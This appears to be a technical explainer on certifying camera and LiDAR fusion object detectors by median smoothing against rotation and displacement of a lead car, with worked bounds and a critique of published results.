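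*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the same guarantee from a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(v)$ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. LipNeXt needs a special architecture to get such a bound, while smoothing provides one even for a detector whose output jumps at many voxel boundaries.

### Medians for numerical outputs

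A detector's confidence and box coordinates are numbers, so they can't be smoothed by majority vote. They can be averaged over the noisy copies, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) still defines its smoothed model as an average. However, the basic guarantee for an average depends on the whole range of values that the output could take. Suppose the detector's confidence in the car ahead is exactly 0.9 on every noisy copy, and the input shifts by half a standard deviation of the noise. The average is then guaranteed only to be at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - 0.5) = 0.78$, which is below the required 0.8. The guarantee is much weaker for a distance that can lie anywhere between 0 and 70 metres. If every copy puts the car at exactly 10 metres, the same shift yields a guaranteed range of 4.1 to 20 metres.

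Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the average with the median and obtained the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method, median smoothing, treats a number as a collection of votes. For any threshold $y$, each noisy copy either exceeds $y$ or doesn't, and the vote formula limits how fast that share can change. Let $h_q(x)$ be the $q$-th percentile of the output under noise, formally the largest $y$ such that at most a share $q$ of copies give $y$ or less. If the input shifts by at most $d$, then

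$$h_{\underline{q}}(x) \le h_q(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{q}}(x), \qquad \underline{q} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - d/\sigma\big), \quad \overline{q} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + d/\sigma\big).$$

For the median, $q = 0.5$ and $\Phi^{-1}(q) = 0$, so a shift of half a standard deviation can lower the median no further than the original 30.85th percentile and raise it no further than the 69.15th. If every copy gives 0.9, both percentiles are 0.9 and the shift can't change the median. A few extreme outputs don't affect these bounds, because they change only the tails of the distribution.

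*LipSSD* (2026), which develops object detectors with limited Lipschitz constants, describes median smoothing as attractive because it works directly on a detector's structured output, but difficult to deploy where detection must be fast.

### Separate noise for camera and LiDAR

Huang and colleagues extended median smoothing to a fusion system by adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ to every pixel value and noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ to every point coordinate. Suppose the image may move by a distance of at most $M_x$ and the point cloud by at most $M_p$, both at once. The two changes combine into a single shift, measured in standard deviations of noise:

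$$D = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}.$$

The smoothed confidence on every permitted input is then at least the $\Phi(-D)$ percentile of the confidence on the original input.

The proof has three steps. The first changes the units by dividing every pixel value by $\sigma_x$ and every point coordinate by $\sigma_p$. In the new units, all the noise is standard normal and any permitted change has a length of at most $D$. The rescaling is used only in the proof, and the detector still receives its data in the usual units.

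*Shifting a set.* Let $A$ be any set of inputs, and suppose that a noisy copy of the original input lands in $A$ with probability $v$. Fix a shift of length $D$, and let $t$ be the position of a point along the direction of the shift, measured from the original input. Let $H$ be the half-space of all points with $t \le \Phi^{-1}(v)$. A noisy copy lands in $H$ with probability $v$ too, because its position $t$ is a standard normal variable. The shift multiplies the probability density at each point by

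$$e^{Dt - D^2/2},$$

which grows with $t$. Since $A$ and $H$ start with equal probability, so do the part of $A$ outside $H$ and the part of $H$ outside $A$. The first part has the larger values of $t$ throughout, so after the shift it has at least as much probability as the second. Hence $A$ keeps at least as much probability as $H$, and $H$ keeps exactly $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(v) - D)$. A shorter shift leaves $A$ with at least this much.

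*From sets to the median.* Let $L$ be the $\Phi(-D)$ percentile of the confidence on the original input, and pick any number $y$ below $L$. By the definition of a percentile, at least a share $1 - \Phi(-D) = \Phi(D)$ of noisy copies have a confidence above $y$. Let $A$ be the set of inputs with a confidence above $y$. After the shift, the share of copies in $A$ is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(D)) - D\big) = \Phi(0) = \tfrac12,$$

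so the new median is at least $y$. This holds for every $y$ below $L$, and therefore the new median is at least $L$. The same argument in the other direction gives the upper limit.

The proof holds even if the confidence is discontinuous. The two point clouds must contain the same number of points in matching order, because the distance $M_p$ is otherwise undefined. To handle points that appear or vanish, researchers delete random parts of the input instead of adding noise.

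### From a percentile to a rank among 1,000 copies

Take $\sigma_x = \sigma_p = 0.25$, the values that Huang and colleagues used for the turning car, and suppose that one small step of the turn moves the image by $M_x = 0.10$ and the point cloud by $M_p = 0.075$ metres. These two distances are chosen for easy arithmetic. An image distance of 0.10 would allow all 16,704 values to change by 0.0008 each. A point-cloud distance of 0.075 would allow one point to move by 7.5 centimetres or 1,000 points to move by 2.4 millimetres each. The combined shift is

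$$D = \sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5,$$

so the 30.85th percentile is a lower limit for the smoothed confidence.

Nobody can compute that percentile exactly for a neural network, so the wrapper runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies, sorts the confidences and picks one that almost certainly lies at or below the true percentile. It must pick a lower rank than the 308th smallest, because that value would be too high about half the time.

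How much lower depends on the permitted chance of error. Huang and colleagues wanted 95 per cent confidence in the whole certificate and split the 60-degree range into 600 steps, each with its own bound. If each bound is wrong with a probability of at most $0.05/600 = 0.000083$, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most 0.05. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works even if the errors are related, but the permitted chance of error must be divided by the correct number of bounds. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) found that some earlier smoothing papers had done this division incorrectly.

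The 254th smallest confidence is a safe lower bound on the true percentile if at least 254 of the 1,000 copies have confidences at or below that percentile. Each copy does with a probability of at least 0.3085, so by the binomial distribution, the chance that 253 or fewer do is at most 0.000064, which is within the allowance. The same calculation for the 255th smallest gives 0.000085, just over the allowance. The certified confidence is therefore the 254th smallest value, which is entry 253 in a program that counts from zero. If that value is 0.8 or more, the detection property holds for this step.

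A complete box needs more bounds because it has seven numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit. That makes 14 bounds per step and 8,400 for the whole turn. Dividing 0.05 by 8,400 lowers the lower rank only from 254 to 246, so a looser correction would gain little. Extra copies help more. With 10,000 copies and the original allowance, the rank is 2,912, which is the 29.1st percentile of the sample instead of the 25.4th.

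The use of 1,000 copies also limits the shift that can be certified to 2.35. The lowest rank available is the smallest of all the confidences, and it fails as a bound if every copy is above the true percentile $q$. The chance of that is at most $(1-q)^{1000}$, which stays within the allowance only if $q$ is at least 0.93 per cent, corresponding to a shift of 2.35. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to only 3.11.

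With $\sigma_x = 0.25$ and an unchanged point cloud, a shift of 2.35 corresponds to an image distance of 0.59. The faint haze from the first section is at a distance of 1.3, so no detector can be certified against it at this noise level. Certifying it would require image noise of at least 0.55, and even then the certificate would depend on the least confident of the 1,000 copies.

The bound applies to the exact median, but a vehicle would output the median of a limited number of copies. With 100 copies, the sample median falls below the true 40th percentile up to 3 per cent of the time. To allow for this error, an engineer can certify the 40th percentile instead. For a shift of 0.5, the formula gives $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.4) - 0.5)$, so the certificate has to use the 22.6th percentile of the original confidences.

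### Choosing the two noise levels

More noise reduces the effect of a change of any given size. In the table, $M_x = 0.10$ and $M_p = 0.075$ stay fixed while one or both noise levels are doubled. The last column gives the safe rank among 1,000 copies.

| Image noise | LiDAR noise | Combined shift | Percentile | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.9 | 254 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 33.5 | 279 |
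| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 35.9 | 303 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 40.1 | 343 |

Doubling the image noise helps more here because the image contributes more to the combined shift. But more noise also makes the detector less accurate and spreads out its confidences, so a higher percentile can correspond to a lower confidence. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found that a noise level of 0.25 was best for a certified distance of 0.5. With it, they certified 49 per cent of images and classified 67 per cent correctly without an attack. For a distance of 3, the best noise level was 1.0, and these figures dropped to 12 and 44 per cent.

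An example in which the confidence responds linearly shows how the two effects combine. Suppose it can change by 0.1 per unit of image distance and by 0.4 per metre of point-cloud distance, and that the median on the original input is 0.85. With both noise levels at 0.25, the noise makes the confidence vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{(0.1 \times 0.25)^2 + (0.4 \times 0.25)^2} = 0.103.$$

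A shift of 0.5 then lowers the certified confidence by $0.5 \times 0.103 = 0.052$ to 0.798, just short of the threshold. Reducing the LiDAR noise to 0.108 raises the combined shift to 0.8 and lowers the relevant percentile from the 30.9th to the 21.2nd. But it also cuts the standard deviation to 0.05, so the shift lowers the certified confidence by only 0.04, to 0.81. An engineer who looked only at the percentile would therefore have changed the LiDAR noise in the wrong direction. Both confidence figures ignore sampling error.

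For a linear response, the best ratio of the two noise levels is

$$\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_p} = \sqrt{\frac{M_x\,k_p}{M_p\,k_x}},$$

where $k_x$ and $k_p$ are the sensitivities, 0.1 and 0.4 in the example. At this ratio the cost equals $k_x M_x + k_p M_p$, which is the true worst case, so smoothing gives nothing away. In words, a sensor needs more noise if its data may change a lot and less if the detector reacts strongly to it. Real detectors are far from linear under 25 centimetres of LiDAR noise, so the formula only suggests where to start. The final choice has to come from trying several pairs on separate validation scenes and counting how many the wrapper certifies, ideally with a detector trained for each pair.

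Huang and colleagues' theorem allows a different noise level for each sensor, but their reported experiments use the same number for both, 0.25 for the turning car and 0.5 for the car at varying distance. The sensors' units differ, so the same number doesn't mean the same amount of noise. The experiments test only this ratio, so they don't show how much a better one would improve the certified rates.

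One could also give every pixel its own noise level. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves a guarantee for this case, and the rescaling argument above applies unchanged. The reason to vary the noise, according to *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), is that some pixels matter more to the decision than others. For the car ahead, that might mean less noise in the middle of the image and more in the sky.

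The theorem assumes the same noise at the original input and at every changed one, so adjusting the noise to each input, as well as to each sensor, can invalidate the guarantee. *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (2022) describes a method that searches for the noise level with the largest certified distance at each image. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that even modest differences in noise between neighbouring inputs can invalidate the guarantee when the input has many dimensions.

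The reason is that changing the noise level changes how far the noisy copies lie from the original image. With 16,704 values and noise of 0.25, nearly all copies lie at a distance between 31.8 and 32.8. With noise of 0.26, the typical distance is 33.6. The two sets of copies hardly overlap, so a base system could work well on one and fail on the other. For the turning car, the safe course is to fix both noise levels before certification and keep them for all 600 steps.

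### Lining up the boxes

So far each noisy copy has produced one number, but a detector returns a list whose length and order can vary between copies. Suppose the lead car is 10 metres away and a parked car is 25 metres away. If 60 per cent of the copies list the lead car first and the others list the parked car first, the first entry has a median distance of 10 metres. Its 69th percentile, the upper limit for a shift of 0.5, is 25 metres. The certified range for the first entry is therefore 10 to 25 metres, even though every copy found both cars in the right places.

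Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes in each copy by score or position before taking medians. They also divide the boxes into bins, either by class label or by which cell of a three-by-three grid contains the box's centre, and treat each bin separately. With bins based on class label, a dog that appears in only some of the copies doesn't shift the entries for cars. They pad short lists with infinity so that every entry has a value in every copy.

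They tested this with the image detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 photographs, using noise of 0.25 and 2,000 copies per photograph. The certified figure is a lower limit on average precision under any change up to a distance of 0.36.

| Alignment | Average precision (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector without smoothing | 48.66 | – |
| Sorted by score | 17.60 | 1.24 |
| Sorted by position | 21.51 | 1.24 |
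| Binned by label, sorted by position | 29.75 | 3.32 |
| Binned by grid cell and label, sorted by position | 32.04 | 4.18 |

Alignment more than tripled the certified figure, but only to 4 per cent, partly because of the noise level. A distance of 0.36 is a shift of 1.44 standard deviations of the noise, so the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, and a box that is missing or misplaced in 8 per cent of the copies loses its certificate. Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector and reduced its recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1 per cent. They take this as a sign that the certified bound is loose, although a stronger attack might have reduced recall further.

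YOLOv3 was not trained on noisy images, so all the figures in the table were obtained with a separate network that removes most of the noise before detection. Without it, the best alignment reached an average precision of 9.49 per cent and a certified average precision of 0.44 per cent. The wrapper can include this step because the theorem applies to any function of the noisy input. The quality of the original detector did not reliably predict the result after smoothing. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were both slightly better than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified figures were less than half of YOLOv3's.

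Huang and colleagues avoid most of the alignment problem because they certify a single car. In each noisy copy, they take the vehicle box with the highest confidence. In busier traffic, this rule could pick a parked car whenever its score is higher, and a failure to detect the lead car could go unnoticed. Considering only boxes centred in the vehicle's own lane would help, but it would introduce a new jump when a box lies near the edge of the lane.

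The vehicle must be able to apply whatever rule is chosen. It cannot, for example, pick the box nearest to the car's true position in each copy, because that position is unknown on the road, even though doing so would give very consistent medians.

Missing boxes limit certification however the boxes are aligned. With 1,000 copies, a shift of 0.5 and the error allowance divided among all 8,400 bounds, the upper limit for each coordinate is the 755th smallest value. If the detector misses the car in 246 or more copies, this value is infinity and the box has no certificate, even if the median looks normal.

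If the system stores headings as angles from 0 to 360 degrees, a car pointing almost straight ahead may have a heading of 1 degree in half of the copies and 359 degrees in the rest. The percentiles then span nearly the full circle. Measuring headings from −180 to 180 degrees relative to the road moves this jump in values to cars that face the other way.

### When the median mixes two objects

Chiang and colleagues point out that a median always returns a value the detector produced, whereas an average of two different boxes may match neither. This is true of each coordinate separately, but the coordinate medians can combine into a box the detector never produced. Suppose the lead car is 16 metres ahead in the vehicle's own lane, and a van is 10 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the right, in the next lane. The wrapper keeps one box per copy.

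| Share of copies | Box | Sideways position | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Lead car | 0 m | 16 m |
| 40% | Van | 3.5 m | 10 m |
| 15% | None | infinity | infinity |
| | **Median** | **3.5 m** | **16 m** |

The median takes its sideways position from the van and its distance from the car. This places an object in an empty stretch of the right-hand lane, where no copy produced a detection. The certificate still holds, because the percentile limits are correct for this smoothed output. But the smoothed system reports an object that doesn't exist and misses the car ahead.

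*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) addresses outputs that fall into several groups. Its wrapper uses a standard clustering algorithm to group the outputs for all the noisy copies. Within each group, it discards the extreme values and averages the rest. It then returns one of these averages at random, choosing each with a probability equal to its group's share of the copies. For every input within a given distance of the original, the method guarantees a minimum probability that the output lies in one of several boxes, one around each group.

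The method is designed for predictors with a real choice of outcomes. One experiment used data from a driving simulator in which a driver either turns left in front of an oncoming automated vehicle or waits for it to pass. The automated vehicle went ahead whenever the predicted probability that the driver would wait was above 95 per cent. With this method, it went ahead when the driver actually turned in 2.5 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 7.5 per cent for ordinary averaging and 16.5 per cent for averaging after the removal of extremes. This measure favours cautious predictors, though, since one that always made the vehicle wait would score zero.

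The second experiment is more convincing. A drone had to fly through one of two gaps between obstacles. In the example Figueiredo and colleagues show, the drone crashed in 36 of 100 flights with the original controller. With trimmed averaging, it steered between the two routes, straight at the obstacles, and crashed in 41, compared with 10 for the clustered version.

Clustering would keep the boxes for the car and the van apart, but choosing between them at random would be wrong because both vehicles are there. The guarantee would also be weak, since the lead car's group contains 45 per cent of the copies and the vote formula guarantees it a share of only 27 per cent after a shift of 0.5. Separate bins for the two lanes work better here because each has its own median and certificate. If the detector finds both vehicles in most copies, neither can distort the other's box.

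Clustered smoothing is more promising one stage later, when the vehicle predicts whether the car ahead will turn or continue, but it still has limitations. The groups must fit into separate axis-aligned boxes, and the wrapper must use the same grouping for all inputs that the certificate covers. The guaranteed probability can also fall as the number of groups grows.

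## Certifying a detector against rotation and displacement of the car ahead

The smoothing theorem covers every change of the input up to a certain distance, and turning the car ahead soon changes the input by more than that. Suppose the car fills 400 pixels of the camera image, and a 30-degree turn changes each of their 1,200 colour values by 0.3. The image then moves by $0.3\sqrt{1200} = 10.4$. With noise of 0.25 and 1,000 copies, the wrapper can certify a distance of at most 0.59. Reaching 10.4 would take noise of 4.4 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would destroy the picture. The LiDAR data move even further. If 1,000 points lie 1.5 metres from the axis of the turn, each travels 0.78 metres, and the point cloud moves by 24.6 metres in total.

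A turn of a tenth of a degree is much easier to cover. The same points move 2.6 millimetres each, and the point cloud as a whole moves by 0.083 metres, a third of a standard deviation of the noise. Huang and colleagues therefore certify a large turn as a series of very small ones.

### Earlier methods for a single sensor

The chain of small steps comes from work on image classifiers. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same difficulty. If a photograph of a car is rotated by 10 degrees, it still shows a car but is far from the original in pixel distance.

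Some physical changes, such as brightening, can be certified without a chain. If someone brightens a photograph by $a$ and the wrapper then brightens it by a random amount $b$, the result is the photograph brightened by $a + b$. The wrapper can therefore add noise to the brightness setting instead of to every pixel, and the vote formula applies to that single number. Li and colleagues used this method to certify correct labels for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs under any brightness change of up to 40 per cent.

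Rotations of a photograph don't add up so neatly. Each one has to interpolate between pixels, so two rotations by 15 degrees give a slightly different picture from one rotation by 30. For these, Li and colleagues go back to ordinary pixel noise and smooth the classifier at a grid of angles $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$. Let $\phi(x,\alpha)$ be the photograph $x$ rotated by $\alpha$, and let $R$ be the smallest distance that the wrapper certifies at any angle on the grid. The label is then safe for the whole range if

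$$\max_{\alpha}\,\min_{i}\,\lVert \phi(x,\alpha) - \phi(x,\alpha_i)\rVert_2 < R,$$

that is, if every rotated photograph lies within $R$ of one on the grid.

To cover the angles between measurements, Li and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the picture changes, which they calculate from the photograph itself. A pixel contributes more to this limit if it lies far from the centre of the rotation or in an area of sharp contrast. If the squared distance to a grid photograph is $g_1$ and $g_2$ at two neighbouring angles $s$ degrees apart, and changes by at most $L$ per degree, then it cannot exceed $(g_1 + g_2 + Ls)/2$ anywhere between them. A second, finer grid keeps $s$ small and adds little computation, because its pictures are only compared with each other and never run through the classifier. For small photographs, with 556 coarse angles and 200 fine ones in each gap, the calculation took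 less than two seconds on average.

With pixel noise of 0.5, this certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs against any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. It certified 9.8 per cent with noise of 0.25 and 20.0 per cent with noise of 1.0.

Point clouds are simpler in one respect, because a rotation moves each point exactly, without interpolation. Two turns about the same axis therefore equal one turn by the sum of their angles. This allows *TPC* to turn the object by random angles instead of adding noise to the coordinates. It certified the correct label for 81.3 per cent of objects under every possible turn about the vertical axis, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The method also worked well on larger point clouds. For objects of 1,024 points and turns of up to 3 degrees, it certified 90.5 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for the verifier 3DCertify.

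Turns about an arbitrary axis don't add up, since 10 degrees about one axis and then 10 about another is not 20 degrees about a third. *TPC* uses a grid for these, with a proved limit on the distance between neighbours. If a rotation by the angle $\theta$, in radians, leads from one to the other, then the distance is at most

$$\theta\,\Big(\sum_i \lVert p_i \rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\lVert p_i \rVert_2$ is the distance of point $i$ from the centre. This certified 69.2 per cent of objects for turns of up to 10 degrees about any axis.

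Huang and colleagues use the grid because a vehicle on the road can add noise to pixels and coordinates but not to the angle of the car ahead. Adding noise to the angle would have the advantage that only one number would be noisy, but the wrapper would have to produce, from the recorded frame, the frames that the sensors would have recorded with the car turned by other angles.

### The procedure

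For the detection property and a turn of up to 30 degrees either way, the procedure of Huang and colleagues has six steps.

1. Divide the range of 60 degrees into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees.
2. Let the simulator produce an image and a point cloud at both ends of each interval. Measure the distance $M_x$ between the two images and the distance $M_p$ between the two point clouds.
3. Divide each distance by the noise level of its sensor, combine the results into a single shift, and look up the percentile that is safe for that shift.
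4. Take the data from the lower end of the interval, make 1,000 noisy copies, run the detector on each and sort the confidences.
5. Read off the value at the safe rank. With 95 per cent confidence overall, it is a lower limit on the smoothed confidence at every angle in the interval.
6. Keep the lowest of the 600 limits. If it is at least 0.8, the scene has a detection certificate.

In the example from the previous section, with an image distance of 0.10 and a point-cloud distance of 0.075, the safe value was the 254th smallest. Suppose that value is above 0.9 in 599 intervals and 0.79 in the other one. The certified confidence for the scene is then 0.79, and the scene counts as uncertified. An engineer could split the failing interval in half and try again, since half the turn gives roughly half the shift. To do so, they would need to have set aside part of the error allowance for the extra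 bounds beforehand.

The published theorem uses the largest $M_x$ and $M_p$ in the whole range for every interval. The pseudocode in the preprint by Huang and colleagues uses each interval's own distances. This is equally valid and never gives a worse result, because fast changes in the picture during one part of the turn no longer worsen the result for parts where it hardly changes.

Centring the noise on the middle of the interval instead of its lower end would reduce the greatest distance to any angle in the interval from 0.1 to 0.05 degrees. In the example, the shift would drop from 0.5 to about 0.25, and the safe percentile would rise from the 30.9th to the 40.1st. This would require 600 extra simulator frames per scene but no extra runs of the detector.

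For changes in the car's distance, the range from 10 to 15 metres is divided into 500 intervals of 1 centimetre. A centimetre is a larger step than a tenth of a degree, and it moves 1,000 points by a combined 0.32 metres. That is 1.26 standard deviations at a noise level of 0.25, but only 0.63 at 0.5. Huang and colleagues use 0.5 here for "ease of robustness certification".

The method also handles several parameters at once, but the number of grid cells multiplies. Certifying one scene in which the car may both turn and change its distance requires 600 × 500 = 300,000 cells, or 300 million runs of the detector.

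### From coordinate ranges to a guaranteed overlap

For the IoU property, the wrapper finds a lower and an upper bound for each of the box's seven numbers in every interval. The pseudocode divides the 5 per cent error allowance by 600 here too, instead of by 8,400, the number of bounds needed for a complete box, but correcting this should change few results.

The limits describe a whole family of possible boxes, and the certificate needs the lowest IoU in the family. Huang and colleagues bound it by dividing the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union. For a given centre and heading, a larger predicted box has both a larger intersection with the true box and a larger union with it. The smallest intersection therefore comes from the smallest permitted box, and the largest union from the largest one. This gives

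$$\mathrm{IoU} \ge \frac{I_{\text{small}}}{V^{*} + V_{\text{large}} - I_{\text{large}}},$$

where $V^{*}$ is the volume of the true box, $V_{\text{large}}$ that of the largest permitted box, and $I_{\text{small}}$ and $I_{\text{large}}$ are lower limits on how much the smallest and the largest box overlap the true one.

A car that points straight ahead shows how the calculation works.

| | True box | Certified range |
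|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 0 m | −0.1 to 0.1 m |
| Vertical position | 0 m | −0.05 to 0.05 m |
| Distance ahead | 10 m | 9.8 to 10.2 m |
| Width | 2 m | 1.9 to 2.1 m |
| Height | 1.5 m | 1.45 to 1.55 m |
| Length | 4 m | 3.8 to 4.2 m |
| Heading | 0° | 0° |

We start with the smallest box, whose footprint measures 1.9 by 3.8 metres, or 7.22 square metres. As its centre moves through the permitted positions, the footprint sweeps over a rectangle of 2.1 by 4.2 metres, or 8.82 square metres. The true footprint covers 8 square metres of this rectangle, leaving 0.82 outside. Even if the small footprint could cover all of that outside area at once, $7.22 - 0.82 = 6.40$ square metres of it would still overlap the true one. The two boxes overlap vertically by at least $(1.5 + 1.45)/2 - 0.05 = 1.425$ metres, so their intersection is at least $6.40 \times 1.425 = 9.12$ cubic metres.

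The largest box has a footprint of 8.82 square metres and sweeps over 10.58 square metres, of which 2.58 lie outside the true footprint. It therefore overlaps the true footprint by at least $8.82 - 2.58 = 6.24$ square metres. It also overlaps the true height by at least 1.475 metres, so the two boxes share at least 9.20 cubic metres. The true box has a volume of 12 cubic metres and the largest box 13.67, so their union is at most $12 + 13.67 - 9.20 = 16.47$ cubic metres. The certified IoU is $9.12/16.47 = 0.55$, just above the threshold of 0.5.

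The real worst case in this family has an IoU of 0.77, so the bound is 0.22 too low. About 0.09 of this gap comes from using the smallest box in the numerator and the largest in the denominator, although no single box is both. The rest comes from the swept area, which counts strips on both sides of the true box even though the predicted box can only be on one side at a time. For an unrotated box, one could check only the extreme cases, as the verifier for the runway detector does.

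The swept-area method is used because it also works for rotated boxes, but uncertainty about the heading makes its bound much looser. If the heading in the example may be anywhere within 3 degrees of the truth, the swept areas grow and the certified IoU drops from 0.55 to 0.42. Huang and colleagues report that under rotation, every detector's certified rate reaches zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6. A bound this loose would give this result even for detectors whose boxes stay fairly accurate.

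The bound also compares the predictions with one fixed true box, although the car turns by up to 0.1 degrees within an interval. A strict certificate would have to add that angle to the heading range.

### What happens between the grid points

Step 2 of the procedure measures the distance between the two ends of an interval, but the certificate needs the distance to every angle in between. Huang and colleagues close this gap with what they call the fine partition assumption. For a single parameter, it states that there is some small width $\tau$ such that in every interval $[a,b]$ narrower than $\tau$,

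$$\lVert T(z_1) - T(z_2) \rVert_2 \le \lVert T(a) - T(b) \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } a \le z_1, z_2 \le b,$$

where $T(z)$ is the image or the point cloud at the parameter value $z$. In words, no two frames from inside the interval differ by more than the frames at its ends.

When a point at distance $r$ from the axis turns rigidly with the car by an angle $\theta$, its old and new positions are $2r\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. This distance grows with the angle up to 180 degrees, so no position along the turn is farther from either end than the ends are from each other. The distance between camera images need not grow with the angle. For example, if the rear window reflects the sun only between 12.34 and 12.36 degrees and turns 50 dark pixels white, the frames at 12.3 and 12.4 degrees may be almost identical, while a frame taken during the reflection is at a distance of 12.2 from both.

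Huang and colleagues call the assumption hard to prove, so they tested it on simulated images from six places. They drew random pairs of frames from intervals of rotation or displacement and plotted the distance between the frames in each pair. No distance exceeded that between the frames at the ends of the interval. This is reasonable evidence, but only for images. The rotation intervals were also just 0.06 degrees wide, narrower than the 0.1 degrees used for certification. The displacement intervals were 7 centimetres wide, more than enough to cover the 1-centimetre steps.

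If the assumption fails in some interval, the measured shift is too small and the procedure reads the limit from too high a percentile. Suppose the measured shift is 0.5 standard deviations but a frame inside the interval is shifted by 1.5. The procedure would use the 30.9th percentile when the safe one is the 6.7th. If the confidence is 0.85 at the higher percentile and 0.6 at the lower, the procedure certifies the scene even though the smoothed confidence might drop to 0.6 at that angle. The certificate would still hold at the tested angles. The stated confidence of 95 per cent accounts only for the random noise, so it doesn't include this risk, and using more noisy copies would not reduce the risk.

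Huang and colleagues had already simulated every scene at steps of 0.01 degrees to attack the detectors. Measuring the distances between those frames would test the assumption at nine more angles in each interval without running the detector again, though it still would not prove the assumption.

### Distances between unordered points

Huang and colleagues describe a point cloud as $N$ unordered points, but they treat it as a fixed array of $3 \times N$ numbers and measure the distance between two clouds as the ordinary Euclidean distance between their arrays. They don't say how to pair the points of the two clouds, or what to do when the clouds differ in size.

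A poor pairing weakens the certificate without making it false. If two points 2 metres apart swap places in the list, the cloud doesn't change, but the array moves by 2.8 metres. A detector that ignores the order of the points gives the same smoothed output for any order, so an engineer may choose the pairing with the smallest distance. If a point has no partner, the distance is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply.

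Pairing each laser beam with itself, the natural choice, fails at the edges of the car, where a beam can slip off the bodywork during the turn. A single return that jumps by 3 metres amounts to 12 standard deviations at a noise level of 0.25, while the procedure can certify at most 2.35. Huang and colleagues report certificates for the LiDAR-only detector SECOND in all 62 scenes for turns of up to 20 degrees. That requires a measured distance below 0.59 metres in every interval of every scene, which is hard to reconcile with beam-by-beam pairing. Their LiDAR certificates therefore depend on how the returns are paired, which the paper does not specify.

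### Results for the turning car

Huang and colleagues tested three fusion detectors (CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net) and two single-sensor detectors (MonoCon, which uses only a camera, and SECOND). They trained all five on 3,500 simulated frames with added noise. The 62 scenes for each kind of movement come from 15 places on one CARLA map. Four of those places appear in all ten combinations of car colour and surroundings. They account for 40 of the scenes, so a weakness at one of them can make a detector fail in ten scenes.

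The table gives the percentage of scenes with a certificate for detection and for IoU, at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. The columns give the largest rotation in either direction.

| Detector | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon, detection | 75.81 | 75.81 | 75.81 | 75.81 | 75.81 |
| MonoCon, IoU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND, detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND, IoU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
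| CLOCs, detection | 88.71 | 66.13 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| CLOCs, IoU | 100 | 87.10 | 69.35 | 67.74 | 53.23 |
| FocalsConv, detection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FocalsConv, IoU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net, detection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.71 |
| MVX-Net, IoU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last detection figure for MVX-Net must be a mistake, because 99.71 per cent is not a possible share of 62 scenes.

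At 30 degrees, CLOCs has an IoU certificate in 53.23 per cent of scenes, while neither single-sensor detector has one in any scene. Huang and colleagues present this as a benefit of fusion. At 15 and 20 degrees, though, SECOND has a certificate in every scene and CLOCs does not, so adding a camera lowered the certified rate at those angles.

Only CLOCs has certificates for both properties, and the paper doesn't report how many scenes have both. This is the most important missing figure, because a vehicle needs both properties at once. At 30 degrees, CLOCs has 31 detection certificates and 33 IoU certificates, so between 2 and 31 scenes have both. At 10 degrees, 55 scenes have both.

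A zero in the table can mean that the detector fails or that the bound is too loose. The search for bad angles separates the two, because it shows in how many scenes the smoothed detector survived every angle tried. For IoU, in numbers of scenes out of 62:

| Detector | Certified, 20° | Survived search, 20° | Certified, 30° | Survived search, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 0 | 46 | 0 | 2 |
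| SECOND | 62 | 62 | 0 | 34 |
| CLOCs | 43 | 61 | 33 | 61 |
| FocalsConv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 0 | 62 | 0 | 62 |

FocalsConv does fail, since the search found a bad angle in every scene. It found none for MVX-Net, which could therefore have anywhere from 0 to 62 robust scenes. At 20 degrees, SECOND is slightly ahead of CLOCs, with 62 robust scenes against at most 61. At 30 degrees, SECOND has between 0 and 34 robust scenes and CLOCs has between 33 and 61. CLOCs is very probably better there, but the gap of 53 percentage points in the certified rates reflects how tight the bounds are as much as how robust the detectors are.

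The detection certificates are much tighter than the IoU certificates. For CLOCs, the certified rate equals the rate measured under the search at every angle range. A detection certificate needs only one lower limit, on the confidence, whereas an IoU certificate combines fourteen limits and loses more tightness when the overlap is calculated.

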